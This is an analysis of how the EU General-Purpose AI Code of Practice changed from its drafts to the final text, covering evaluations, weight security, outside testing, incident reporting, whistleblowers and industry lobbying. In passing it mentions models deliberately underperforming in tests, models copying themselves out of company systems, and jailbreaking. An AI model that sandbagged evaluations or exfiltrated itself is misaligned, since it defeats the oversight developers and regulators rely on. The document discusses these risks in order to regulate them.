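The second draft set detailed standards for evaluations. It asked for internal and external validity, reproducible results, and what the chairs called portability, meaning that others could easily run the tests themselves. For the most severe risks, it aimed for the standard of peer review at a major machine-learning conference or journal. Companies could use less rigorous evaluations where appropriate if they recorded that they had done so.

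The final Code includes validity and reproducibility as firm requirements for full assessments, but not portability or the comparison with peer review. The duty to share evaluation tools has become a recital in which companies recognise the advantages of cooperating.

The standard for good methods also changed. In the second draft, state-of-the-art evaluations were those that "the majority of AI safety researchers" would count among the best indicators. The final glossary describes the state of the art as the forefront that "goes beyond best practice", and defines best practice as what the developers of these models accept as best. The reference point is now the industry's norm, which companies must exceed, instead of researchers' judgment. That could be a high bar where companies already test well, but quite a low one for a risk that they all neglect.

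On elicitation, the chairs replaced the comparison of engineering hours with a comparison of results. A company must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could, and must also test it with the kinds of tools its customers are likely to give it. This is a better standard in principle, since the aim is for the company to find a capability before an attacker does. But it's much harder to verify, because an inspector can count hours but can't easily show that a criminal group would have got more out of a model than the company did.

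Some evaluation and monitoring duties became stricter. Under the second draft, companies were to strive for methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming in a test. The final Code requires them to use state-of-the-art techniques to do so. It also requires them to evaluate whether their safeguards work, including against jailbreaking (prompting a model so that it ignores its restrictions) and attacks that use further training. The second draft required companies to monitor a released model only for risks in the highest tier, while the final text requires appropriate monitoring for every systemic risk they identify.

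The final Code is also more specific about evaluators' qualifications and the time they should have. It lists indicative qualifications, such as a relevant doctorate or three years' experience, and gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That period is an example, but the AI Office could cite it if a company allowed only three days.

### Security of model weights

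Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot take them back. RAND, an American research institute, has defined security levels for protecting weights. The third level, SL3, is meant to stop well-resourced attackers without state backing.

The first draft set no security level. The chairs added SL3 in the second draft after respondents asked for more concrete safeguards, and wrote that they expected feedback on the choice. The second draft also covered theft by insiders, and it encouraged but did not require companies to go above SL3 if they expected attacks from states. The third draft kept SL3 as the minimum, allowed an equivalent, and referred to SL4 and SL5 as goals to achieve under the detailed measures.

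The final Code does not mention SL3 by name. Each company defines its own Security Goal, specifying which attackers it intends to keep out. In its Model Report, the company must explain how far its security matches international standards or other guidance, and the Code cites the RAND report only as an example of such guidance.

Much of SL3 nevertheless remains in the definitions. The Security Goal must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these external attackers as about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure in place but no existing access to the company. This is in substance the attacker that the earlier drafts used SL3 to stop. The glossary also makes whatever follows the word "including" a minimum, so companies must cover both groups.

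Most of the specific safeguards are also in the final text. Both texts require companies to keep a register of every copy of the weights, encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, limit who can access them and check the background of staff who might gain access. The final text counts AI models as insiders and includes safeguards against a model copying itself out of the company's systems. It also requires companies to plan for any "other expected threat actors". For a company that expects a state to attack, this is stricter than the encouragement in the second draft.

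The loosening is mainly in how the rules apply:

- A company may replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change.
- It may phase in the safeguards as the model becomes more capable. The second draft wanted them for every copy of the weights, from before training.
- A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download.
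- The listed protections now cover the weights. The earlier drafts also covered other valuable secrets, such as unreleased algorithmic insights.

The exemption makes sense in most cases, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the text doesn't specify how to compare two models. A model might be worse overall but better at finding software vulnerabilities, and a company could argue that the exemption applied in order to save money.

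Leaving out algorithmic insights follows the wording of Article 55, which requires companies to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. But it leaves a gap, because a rival who learns how a company trained its model may be able to build a similar one without access to the weights.

The chairs loosened the security duty overall, but much less than removing the reference to RAND's SL3 suggests. They had their own reasons to avoid a fixed reference to a scale that the EU doesn't control and that RAND, a private institute, could revise. They could have met that concern by writing all of SL3 into the Code, but they included only most of it.

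### Reviewing the Framework

The second draft required a company to assess whether its Framework was adequate for its models and, separately, whether it had followed the Framework. The company had to assess adequacy every six months, or within four weeks of notifying the AI Office about a new model if that came sooner. It had to assess adherence for each model six months after release. It had to report both results to its board or an equivalent body.

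The chairs said these assessments were meant to help companies find weaknesses early enough to fix them during development. The third draft kept a commitment to assess the Framework's adequacy and update it accordingly.

The final Code keeps the adequacy assessment but calls it a "Framework assessment", which covers both adequacy and adherence. The company must carry one out every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework no longer fits its models or that the company is no longer following the Framework. Such grounds can include a serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities. If the assessment reveals a risk of future breaches, the company must write a plan to fix the problem.

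The regular interval between reviews doubled, which is a long time for models that companies replace within months. But the final Code requires extra reviews after serious incidents or other significant changes, which the second draft only encouraged. Reviews also cover the next 12 months, up from nine in the second draft. Companies might do more reviews than before if they take the triggers seriously, but will do half as many if they don't.

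One of the dropped KPIs in this part measured whether a company's Framework was comparable in rigour, breadth and depth to those of other companies with similar risks. The final text replaces it with a rule that is stronger, at least on paper. Every company must keep its Framework at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as better than what the industry accepts as best practice. If the AI Office enforced that literally, a lagging company would have to overtake the leaders. It's hard to imagine every company being ahead of the industry's norm at once, so enforcement will probably be gentler.

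### One launch under both texts

Suppose the imaginary company with 400 researchers now trains its most capable model yet and knows in advance that the model will count as one with systemic risk.

| Stage | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final training run | Framework written, evaluators ready, SL3 security in place | Security in place, possibly phased in; Framework due within four weeks of notifying the Commission |
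| During training | Assessments at set milestones | Light tests at points the company has chosen and justified |
| Before staff use the model | Assessment with evaluations, fully documented | Company must judge the risks acceptable; no full assessment required |
| Before sale | Assessment with evaluations, fully documented | Full assessment; sale only if risks are acceptable |
| Six months after release | Re-run all evaluations for the highest tier and half of the others; review the Framework | Updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
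| Twelve months after release | Repeat the six-monthly checks | Review the Framework; another updated report unless an exception applies |

If the company followed the draft's example of a milestone at each two- to four-fold increase in compute, it would stop to assess risks three to six times between using 1 per cent of the training compute and finishing the run. If its Model Report relied on 40 evaluations, half of them for the highest risk tier, 30 would need high validity to meet the KPIs. Of the 20 for the highest tier, 16 would need to use state-of-the-art methods and ten would need to have been reproduced. Under the final Code, all 40 must be state of the art, valid and reproducible, but the Code doesn't specify how many evaluations are enough or how many hours to spend on them.

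Suppose a test halfway through training suggests that the model can guide a novice through part of making a pathogen. Under the second draft, the company would gather more evidence before its next milestone and then apply whatever stopping conditions it had written into its Framework. Under the final Code, it would have to assess the risk more thoroughly and could continue development only if it judged that risk acceptable.

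The final Code therefore requires a firmer response once a company finds a danger, while the second draft would have made companies look for dangers earlier and more thoroughly. The final version may well be stricter for a careful company, but a careless one that picks few trigger points and runs weak tests might release a model without ever seeing a result that required it to stop.

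## Outside checks and disclosure, draft by draft

A company that tests its own model badly may not realise it, and may have little reason to find out. Outsiders can catch the mistake if they can test the model, read the company's evidence or hear from its employees. The chairs rewrote the rules on all three between drafts, and made some of them stricter.

| Duty | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code | Change from second draft to final |
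|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | "Sufficient" testing, undefined | Only for added risk or missing expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is "similarly safe" or the company finds no evaluator | Tightened |
| Researchers' access after release | "Meaningful" testing, as appropriate | "Non-restrictive" access to the released model | "Exploratory" assessments | Free access for selected evaluators, including to versions with fewer safeguards | Mostly tightened |
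| Model Report to the AI Office | Before release | At release | Required for each released model | At release, or up to 15 business days later | Loosened |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | The same, or a similar document | Relevant information, "where necessary" | Summaries, if necessary | Loosened |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Tightened |
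| Whistleblowers | Channels and protections | Main duties of the EU directive | No retaliation; yearly notice of a mailbox | Examples of a healthy risk culture | Loosened |

### Tests by outsiders before release

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or suitable third parties. It listed no exemptions but didn't define "sufficient". The chairs asked readers when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who was fit to do it.

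The answers pulled in opposite directions. According to the chairs' notes in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some respondents wanted stricter rules and others wanted outside testing to be entirely voluntary. Companies objected that few qualified testers existed, that the work could be onerous and unnecessary, and that the rule might grow into a system of official approval. The chairs settled on a compromise. Outsiders would carry out the relevant parts of a risk assessment only for risks that met at least one of these conditions:

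- The company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- The company lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment required information sensitive to national security.

The chairs cited their reading of recital 114 of the AI Act, which mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. That wording gives companies a decent argument that the Act does not require outside testers.

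The compromise left the decision largely to the company. A company could skip outside testing if it considered itself expert and its model unremarkable, but had to bring in outside assessors if it admitted a gap in its expertise. The companies that most needed outside testing were therefore probably the least likely to get it. The chairs stressed that even where the duty applied, a company could disagree with the assessors as long as it recorded the disagreement in its Model Report.

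The third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, reversed the default, so that companies would obtain independent external assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". They could no longer avoid this duty by citing their own expertise.

Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the third draft for safeguards "considerably diluted from the first draft", and thought it would work more as a compliance tool for companies than as a way to raise standards. But Marcus welcomed that the draft made it harder for companies to "self-exclude" from external assessment. That praise carries some weight because it came from a critic. The chairs had made concessions to companies on external assessment in December, and reversed most of them in March.

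Both sides kept pushing for changes in the last round. The think tank "interface" wanted outside assessment by default, with companies exempt only if they found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, complained that some provisions went beyond the Act or were "inconsistent with ecosystem readiness".

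In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues kept external testing as the default. For each systemic risk, a company must have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff, unless one of two exemptions applies. The evaluators must know the risk well, have experience of testing models and protect confidential information. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, which can include access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. Without this rule, a company could use the test questions to train its next model to pass.

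The company must also include any available reports from the evaluators in its Model Report and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must justify relying on an exemption.

The second draft had outsiders conduct "relevant parts of risk assessment", and the third referred to risk assessments "including model evaluations", but the final Code requires only the evaluations. Outsiders may measure how well a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but the company alone judges how likely an attack is and whether that likelihood is acceptable. The company also no longer has to record its disagreements with the evaluators, although it must describe whether and how their input informed its decision to proceed.

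### When a model counts as "similarly safe"

A company may skip outside testing for a risk if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
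- The company knows the model well. The Code presumes this for the company's own models, and for other models only if the company has everything it would need to assess them fully, including the weights.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model. It must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. It must leave a margin for error where it is uncertain about its information or measurements.

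Suppose the imaginary company already has Model A, which has passed a full assessment and is available to customers only through the company's own servers. Model A scores 41 on a biology benchmark and 25 on a hacking benchmark (both scores are invented). The company now plans three more models.

| New model | Difference from Model A | Outside tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | Smaller and cheaper; scores 38 on biology and 22 on hacking; same tools and safeguards | None for these risks |
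| Model C | Still scores 41 on biology, but 40 on hacking | Required for cyber offence, not for biology |
| Model D | Identical to Model B, but anyone can download it | Probably required for both |

Model C shows that the exemption applies to each risk separately. A company can't avoid outside tests of a large gain in hacking ability just because the model's biology score is unchanged. Model D has the same scores as Model B, but its users can remove the safeguards and the company can't stop them, which creates a materially different route to harm.

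The biggest improvement on the second draft is in which models a company can use as a reference. Under that draft, a company could compare its model with others already on the EU market that met a definition of similarity. This could have let it justify a risky release by pointing to a rival's equally risky model. Under the final Code, a rival's model will rarely qualify, because the company would need that model's weights and the other information required for a full assessment.

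The exemption still has weak points. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody outside the company tested it. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has up to six months to find another or complete the tests it had skipped, and the Code does not expressly require it to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. Small permitted gains might also add up to a large one if Model B could serve as the reference for Model E, and Model E for Model F. The text doesn't clearly rule this out, though a company that noticed the gains adding up would have "other reasonable grounds" for concern and would lose the exemption.

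### When a company finds no evaluator

The other exemption covers a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint one, it may rely on its own tests, but it must treat the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

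Twenty business days is four weeks, the period interface had proposed. The chairs did not adopt the whole proposal, which left no room for the "similarly safe" exemption. The second draft had already let companies proceed without outsiders after a "good faith effort" to find them, but it did not say how long they had to search or require them to count the lack of outsiders as uncertainty.

Outside evaluators could be hard to find. Marcus reported the drafters' estimate that the systemic-risk rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies at any one time. If 15 companies each released two models a year that needed outside tests for all four fixed risks, they would need 120 sets of tests a year. Few organisations have the skills to run them, and much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons is secret. This supports the companies' argument that the field was immature.

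But a rule that applies only once the field matures may keep it small, because testing organisations need customers. interface made this argument, writing that a firm default would give new evaluators the certainty they needed to enter the market. Cost is a weaker objection. Marcus argued that testing, monitoring and transparency together take only a small fraction of the computing power needed to train any model in scope.

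Time may be the more serious problem for a company in a hurry. If it spends 20 business days advertising for evaluators and then gives them the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests, it needs eight weeks. A company that starts looking only when its model is ready will face either a long delay or questions from the AI Office about whether its search was "early".

### Access for researchers after release

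Outsiders often find problems that nobody thought to test for before release. The first draft required companies to enable independent testing of released models, which could include giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against them. The chairs reported that few respondents objected, and they added details in the second draft. Providers of closed models would create a "safe harbour" that let researchers who followed agreed rules test the model and publish their findings without fear of reprisal. Under the draft KPIs, companies would grant access within 30 days of a formal request, and researchers could publish after giving 60 days' notice.

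The third draft kept a commitment to facilitate exploratory outside assessments. The final Code places the duty under post-market monitoring and requires a company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable released version of the model for the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, if available;
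- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests.

Access to a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has few safeguards, is a gain over the second draft, which provided for access only to deployed models. Tests of a released model often show whether its refusals work, while tests of a helpful-only version show what an attacker could do after getting past them.

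The final text also bars a company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. That is about 42 calendar days, compared with 60 in the draft KPI. The company may not train its models on the researchers' tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against the researchers legally or technically for testing or publishing. The researchers must not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings as a threat.

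Other changes help the company. It decides how many evaluators are adequate and chooses them, although it must publish its selection criteria. The 30-day deadline for granting access is gone. The ban on retaliation protects "the independent external evaluators", so it's unclear whether it covers a researcher the company rejected who tests the model through an ordinary account. The company also doesn't have to provide this access for any risk on which the model counts as similarly safe.

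### When the AI Office receives the Model Report

The timing of the Model Report moved in only one direction between drafts. The first draft required a company to send its report to the AI Office before making the decision the report supported, in particular before putting a new model on the market. It had to be the same report the company used internally for that decision, which would have stopped the company from writing a reassuring version for the regulator.

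In the second draft, the report was due by the time of release. The chairs explained that they had set the new deadline because companies feared an earlier one "might suggest requiring approval before deployment". They still encouraged companies to send the report two weeks early.

In the final Code, the report is still due by the time of release, but Measure 7.7 adds a grace period and drops the encouragement to send it early. A company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, or three weeks, if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. It must send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains:

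- the company's detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions that would undermine it;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed;
- any information suggesting that the model materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new way to make models more capable.

The interim report does not have to include evaluation results, sample outputs, descriptions of safeguards or outside evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for it for up to three weeks after release.

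The companies' worry about approval was understandable, since the AI Act has no approval stage for general-purpose models, and a regulator that received every report before release might come under pressure to clear models informally. But the chairs could have addressed this by stating that the AI Office's silence did not mean consent and that companies need not wait for an answer. An early report would still have given officials time to ask questions while the company could easily act on them.

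The delay matters most for models that anyone can download. If a late report reveals a serious flaw, a company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

Marcus had welcomed the third draft's mechanism for sharing information before deployment and hoped the chairs would strengthen it. Some early disclosure survived. The Framework is due two weeks before release, and the company must give the AI Office access within five business days, so officials should have it about a week before the model comes out. However, it contains no results for the new model.

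The loosening affected when companies must disclose information to the AI Office much more than what they must disclose. The final Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe how the company intends the model to behave and, at a high level, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The company may not redact anything from the AI Office's copy unless a national security law requires it.

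### What the public gets to read

Each draft required less public disclosure than the one before. Under the first, a company had to publish its Framework and safety reports, but it could redact information that would substantially increase systemic risk, or commercial secrets if disclosing them would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society.

In the second draft, the chairs said they had eased these requirements after companies called publication "overly burdensome" and said it went beyond the Act. They presented the right to redact sensitive commercial information as part of the concession, but the first draft already contained that right in nearly the same words. The substantive change was that, instead of the Model Report, a company could publish "similar documents" such as a model card or system card, the shorter summaries that companies typically release with a new model.

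The commitment in the third draft no longer named the documents. Companies would publish information relevant to public understanding of systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". The final Code names the documents again but requires only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A company may remove sensitive commercial information without weighing the benefit of disclosing it. It need not publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe model, or a Framework summary if all its models are similarly safe.

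The duties on outside checks and disclosure weakened more steadily than any other, and the companies' legal argument for weakening them was among their strongest. Article 55 does not require companies to publish their risk assessments. The Act does require them to publish a summary of their training content, which suggests that lawmakers left risk assessments out deliberately.

Even so, the condition in the final Code may be demanding. Independent researchers can't check a company's methods, or warn about a risk it has missed, without some account of what it did. A company would struggle to argue that publishing nothing about its most capable model was compatible with reducing systemic risk. But the wording lets the company decide first what is necessary, and the public can't see what it left out.

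### Reporting serious incidents

Incident reporting became much stricter. The first two drafts repeated the Act's requirement that companies report serious incidents "without undue delay" but set no number of days. In the second draft, the chairs wrote that what counted as undue depended on how serious the incident was and whether it was still going on. Measure 9.3 of the final Code sets four deadlines.

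| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

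The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough, so the company can't wait for proof. If it learned on a Monday that attackers had probably used its model to permanently knock out a power grid, it would have to report by Wednesday, except in exceptional circumstances. It could explain the root cause later. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

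Under these deadlines, a company that uses the grace period for its Model Report might have to report a death caused by a newly released model before it has sent the AI Office its full evidence that the model was safe.

A few other details changed as well:

- The second draft told companies to focus on incidents that were easier to identify, a list that left out breaches of fundamental rights. The final Code gives such breaches their own deadline, so a company may have to report unlawful discrimination as an incident even if it did not assess discrimination as a systemic risk.
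- The second draft suggested searching police reports, news and social media for incidents. The final text requires companies to review such sources.
- Companies must keep their records for at least five years, up from 12 months.
- The first draft required companies to report near misses, the second only encouraged it, and the final Code requires information on them only as part of a report on a serious incident.

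The final text is weaker than the first draft only on near misses. These are often the best warning a regulator can get, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. A company may have to update its Model Report after a near miss, so the AI Office may still learn of it, but later.

The rule works only if the company notices the incident. A developer that hosts its own model can search its logs, while one that releases the weights may learn of an incident only from the news. The final Code asks both to tell customers and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents, which helps but doesn't fully solve the problem.

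### Whistleblower protection

The text supports part of Torchio and Goodger's complaint that the final Code lost its whistleblower protections.

In the first draft, companies committed to creating channels for whistleblowers and protecting those who used them. The second draft required companies with more than 50 employees to provide confidential channels, acknowledge a report within seven days, respond within three months and protect whistleblowers from dismissal, demotion or harassment. Most of this repeated the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937. The chairs said they had listed the main obligations because respondents asked them to.

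The third draft reduced the whistleblower protections to a short commitment. Companies would not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks, and would tell workers once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports. Marcus described the protections as "seemingly stripped back". But much of the removed text had restated duties that companies with more than 50 employees already had under the directive.

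The final Code has no separate commitment on whistleblowers. Companies must "promote a healthy risk culture", and the Code lists seven example indicators of such a culture. These include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. The description of retaliation is broader than before and covers legal action, poor performance reviews and a hostile work environment. According to a recital, the measure does not affect any duty under the directive.

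So the chairs kept the protection against retaliation, but changed it from a promise to an example of a healthy risk culture. The AI Office could treat retaliation as a sign of an unhealthy risk culture, but a company could answer that it had met most of the other indicators.

The directive only partly makes up for this. Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to people who report infringements of the Act, but only from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models took effect. The third draft's commitment would have covered that year, as well as information about systemic risks that did not involve a breach of the law.

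Suppose an engineer sees that the company has followed its Framework, but that the Framework overlooks a dangerous capability. The engineer tells the AI Office and is dismissed. Under the third draft, the company would have broken a specific commitment. Under the final Code, the engineer could rely on the directive only by showing that the omission was itself an infringement, and the AI Office would have to decide how much one dismissal shows about the company's culture.

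## What companies asked for and how far the drafters gave way

The four texts show what the chairs changed, but only the second draft often shows why. Linking a change to company pressure requires at least a record of what companies asked for and when. Part of that record is public because Germany keeps a register where lobbyists file the position papers they send to ministries and members of parliament. According to the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), Microsoft sent seven papers on the AI Act between December 2024 and October 2025. The Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) lists six from Google on the Code, one of them 102 pages long.

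These papers went to German officials, and the chairs may never have read them. But the chairs heard from the same companies in surveys and workshops, where the demands were probably much the same.

### Microsoft's five objections

On 10 February 2025, a month before the third draft, Microsoft sent Germany's economics ministry a two-page paper titled *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. Five of the paper's objections concerned the Safety and Security rules.

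Microsoft opposed fixed percentages of engineering hours because they would lock in current ways of testing and discourage automation. It wanted goals for protecting model weights to reflect the risk of each asset, with the details left to existing standards such as ISO 27001. It expected six-monthly reviews to keep safety engineers busy with "redundant documentation", and proposed updates only after major shifts in a model's risk. It said that giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, with computing budgets and engineering support on request, went far beyond current practice, in which companies admit selected assessors under strict rules. It also wanted the Code to cover only models, because the AI Act already regulates the systems that customers build on them.

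| What Microsoft wanted | Third draft | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No percentages of engineering hours | All KPIs gone | "Adequate" staff and budgets | Granted |
| Flexible goals for protecting weights | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | Company sets its goal above a minimum and may substitute equivalent safeguards | Partly granted |
| No six-monthly reviews | Reviews kept | Every 12 months, or sooner with reason | Partly granted |
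| No "non-restrictive" access for evaluators | Outside assessment after release kept | Free access, including to versions with fewer safeguards | Refused |
| No duties reaching into customers' systems | Companies must consider how systems will use the model | Tests with the tools customers are likely to add; monitoring for every systemic risk | Refused |

The chairs fully met only one of Microsoft's demands, the one on the hours target, where Microsoft had its best argument because the target was flawed. On the security of model weights, they accepted Microsoft's approach but kept most of the specific safeguards and a minimum level of attacker that every company must plan for. They conceded very little on customers' systems, and Microsoft repeated that complaint in April.

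### The joint paper

Two weeks after Microsoft's paper, Google sent Germany's digital ministry a more detailed one, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. Several providers had endorsed it, but it does not name them. Every page is marked "Confidential".

Some passages match Microsoft's February paper almost word for word. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, also found identical wording in papers by Google and Microsoft. It concluded that the two rivals had coordinated their positions, and the joint paper supports that conclusion. Companies may lawfully lobby together, but several companies making the same request in the same words should not count as independent judgements that a rule was bad.

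The table below compares the final text with the main demands in the February joint paper and in Microsoft's 8 April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*.

| What companies wanted | When | Final Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination off the fixed list of risks | February | Off the list, but companies must draw on it when listing possible risks | Partly granted |
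| Freedom to choose when to test during training | February | Company chooses and justifies its trigger points | Granted |
| No rules for models used only inside the company | February | No full assessment required, but the company must judge the risks acceptable | Partly granted |
| Removal of the rules on storing weights and controlling access to them | February | Kept | Refused |
| No duty to share testing tools | February | A recital on the advantages of cooperation | Granted |
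| No duty to report disagreements with evaluators | February | No such duty | Granted |
| Company decides whether outside results become public | February | Company may normally delay publication by 30 business days at most | Refused |
| Outside testing before release optional | Both | Required unless an exemption applies | Refused |
| Manipulation off the fixed list of risks | April | Kept, with a wider definition | Refused |
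| No adequacy assessments of individual models | April | Gone; reviews of the Framework remain | Granted |
| No reports of near misses | April | Required only within a report on a serious incident | Partly granted |
| No set qualifications for in-house evaluators | April | Qualifications listed as indicative | Partly granted |

Of the 17 demands in the two tables, companies won five outright, won part of six and lost six. That tally is rough because it counts a rule on sharing tools the same as the rule on outside testing. Companies gained most on how they organise their own work, such as when to test and how much to record, but they did not get most of what they wanted on outside testing.

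### Where the companies lost

In the second draft, a company needed outside assessors if its model added risk or if the company lacked expertise. The joint paper asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional, and to encourage it only when both conditions held. Two weeks later, the chairs made outside assessment the default. Microsoft objected again in April and a group of trade associations objected in May, but the chairs kept the default in the final Code.

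Recital 114 of the AI Act supports the companies' view, so the chairs could have cited it as a reason to retreat, and most of the companies able to sign probably wanted them to. Their decision not to retreat is hard to explain if company pressure determined the text. They did give way on some details. The joint paper called for outside testing only where the added risk was, for instance, "substantial", and the final exemption for similarly safe models disregards minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

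The joint paper's strongest language was about evaluators' access to models. The companies called "non-restrictive", grey-box and white-box access "a red line". The last two let a tester see some or all of a model's internal workings. The companies feared for their security and intellectual property, and wanted outsiders to use models only through an API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests.

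The final Code requires companies to give evaluators free access to the model's written-out reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. Companies could probably provide both through an API, so they may have avoided the access they feared most. But they lost control over publication, and Google, which had sent the paper to the ministry, signed the Code anyway. Companies' stated red lines may therefore be negotiable.

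### One argument, two outcomes

The joint paper argued that large-scale discrimination was not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and depended on how customers deployed the model, so it was "especially difficult to measure" at the level of the model. The chairs took discrimination off the fixed list in March. In April, Microsoft made the same argument about harmful manipulation in nearly the same words, but the chairs kept that risk on the list and widened its definition.

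Pressure alone does not seem to explain why the chairs removed discrimination but kept manipulation, because the companies made the same argument against both. One difference is that the chairs already had doubts about including discrimination. According to the joint paper, they had raised the question of removing it in the feedback form for the second draft. The reaction to the third draft may also have mattered. By the time the chairs considered manipulation, they had faced weeks of criticism for removing discrimination, and a second removal would have drawn more.

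Some of the most criticised cuts don't match any demand in these papers. None of the papers mentions whistleblowers, and none asks for the grace period that lets a company send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late. Companies may have asked for these changes in meetings, or the chairs may have had their own reasons for making them.

### What Google told politicians

Google's papers for politicians were less careful. It complained of compulsory outside risk assessments at every step of development in *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page paper in German that it sent to members of the Bundestag on 17 February. The second draft did not require outside assessments at every step.

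On the same day, Google sent the finance ministry a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warning that outside assessments could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks, and that the KPIs set "perverse incentives". The complaint about incentives was fair for a few of the KPIs.

### Meta, the trade associations and Washington

Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and "a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". These phrases are too general to link to any particular rule. Meta's top lobbyist also said the company would not sign without significant changes.

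CCIA Europe (2024), a trade association for technology companies, had already warned in December, in response to the second draft, that developers' adherence was "seriously at risk" without major improvements. It also found it "perplexing" that the second draft fell short of the first in critical areas, meaning that the text had become worse for companies. Critics, meanwhile, were complaining that the same draft had become weaker.

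Two joint letters followed the third draft:

- In April, fifteen associations from across Europe called the draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. They wanted fewer and simpler reporting obligations but did not name a single safety measure.
- In May, ten associations, including CCIA Europe, published *Putting Simplification into Action*. They objected to compulsory third parties in risk assessments and to complex notification and reporting rules, and warned that the Code could otherwise "deter participation".

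The chairs kept third-party assessment. They allowed companies more time for Model Reports but added deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents.

Industry groups welcomed the final Code with reservations. On the day of publication, Bitkom (2025), the German digital association, said the Code was simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts but still too bureaucratic. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, praised the "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act" (BSA (2025)). Both associations thought they had gained something, but they would have been just as pleased if the chairs had corrected real mistakes, so their reactions do little to show whether the changes were concessions.

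The US government also pushed back against the Code. Kroet reported in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had confirmed receiving a letter of objection from the US Mission to the EU. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which cites Bloomberg, the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome in the letter and pressed the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act.

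News of the letter came in late April, six weeks after the third draft, so it probably can't explain the loss of the KPIs or the removal of discrimination. But American pressure had started before that draft. In February Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI, and President Trump threatened tariffs in response to European fines on technology companies.

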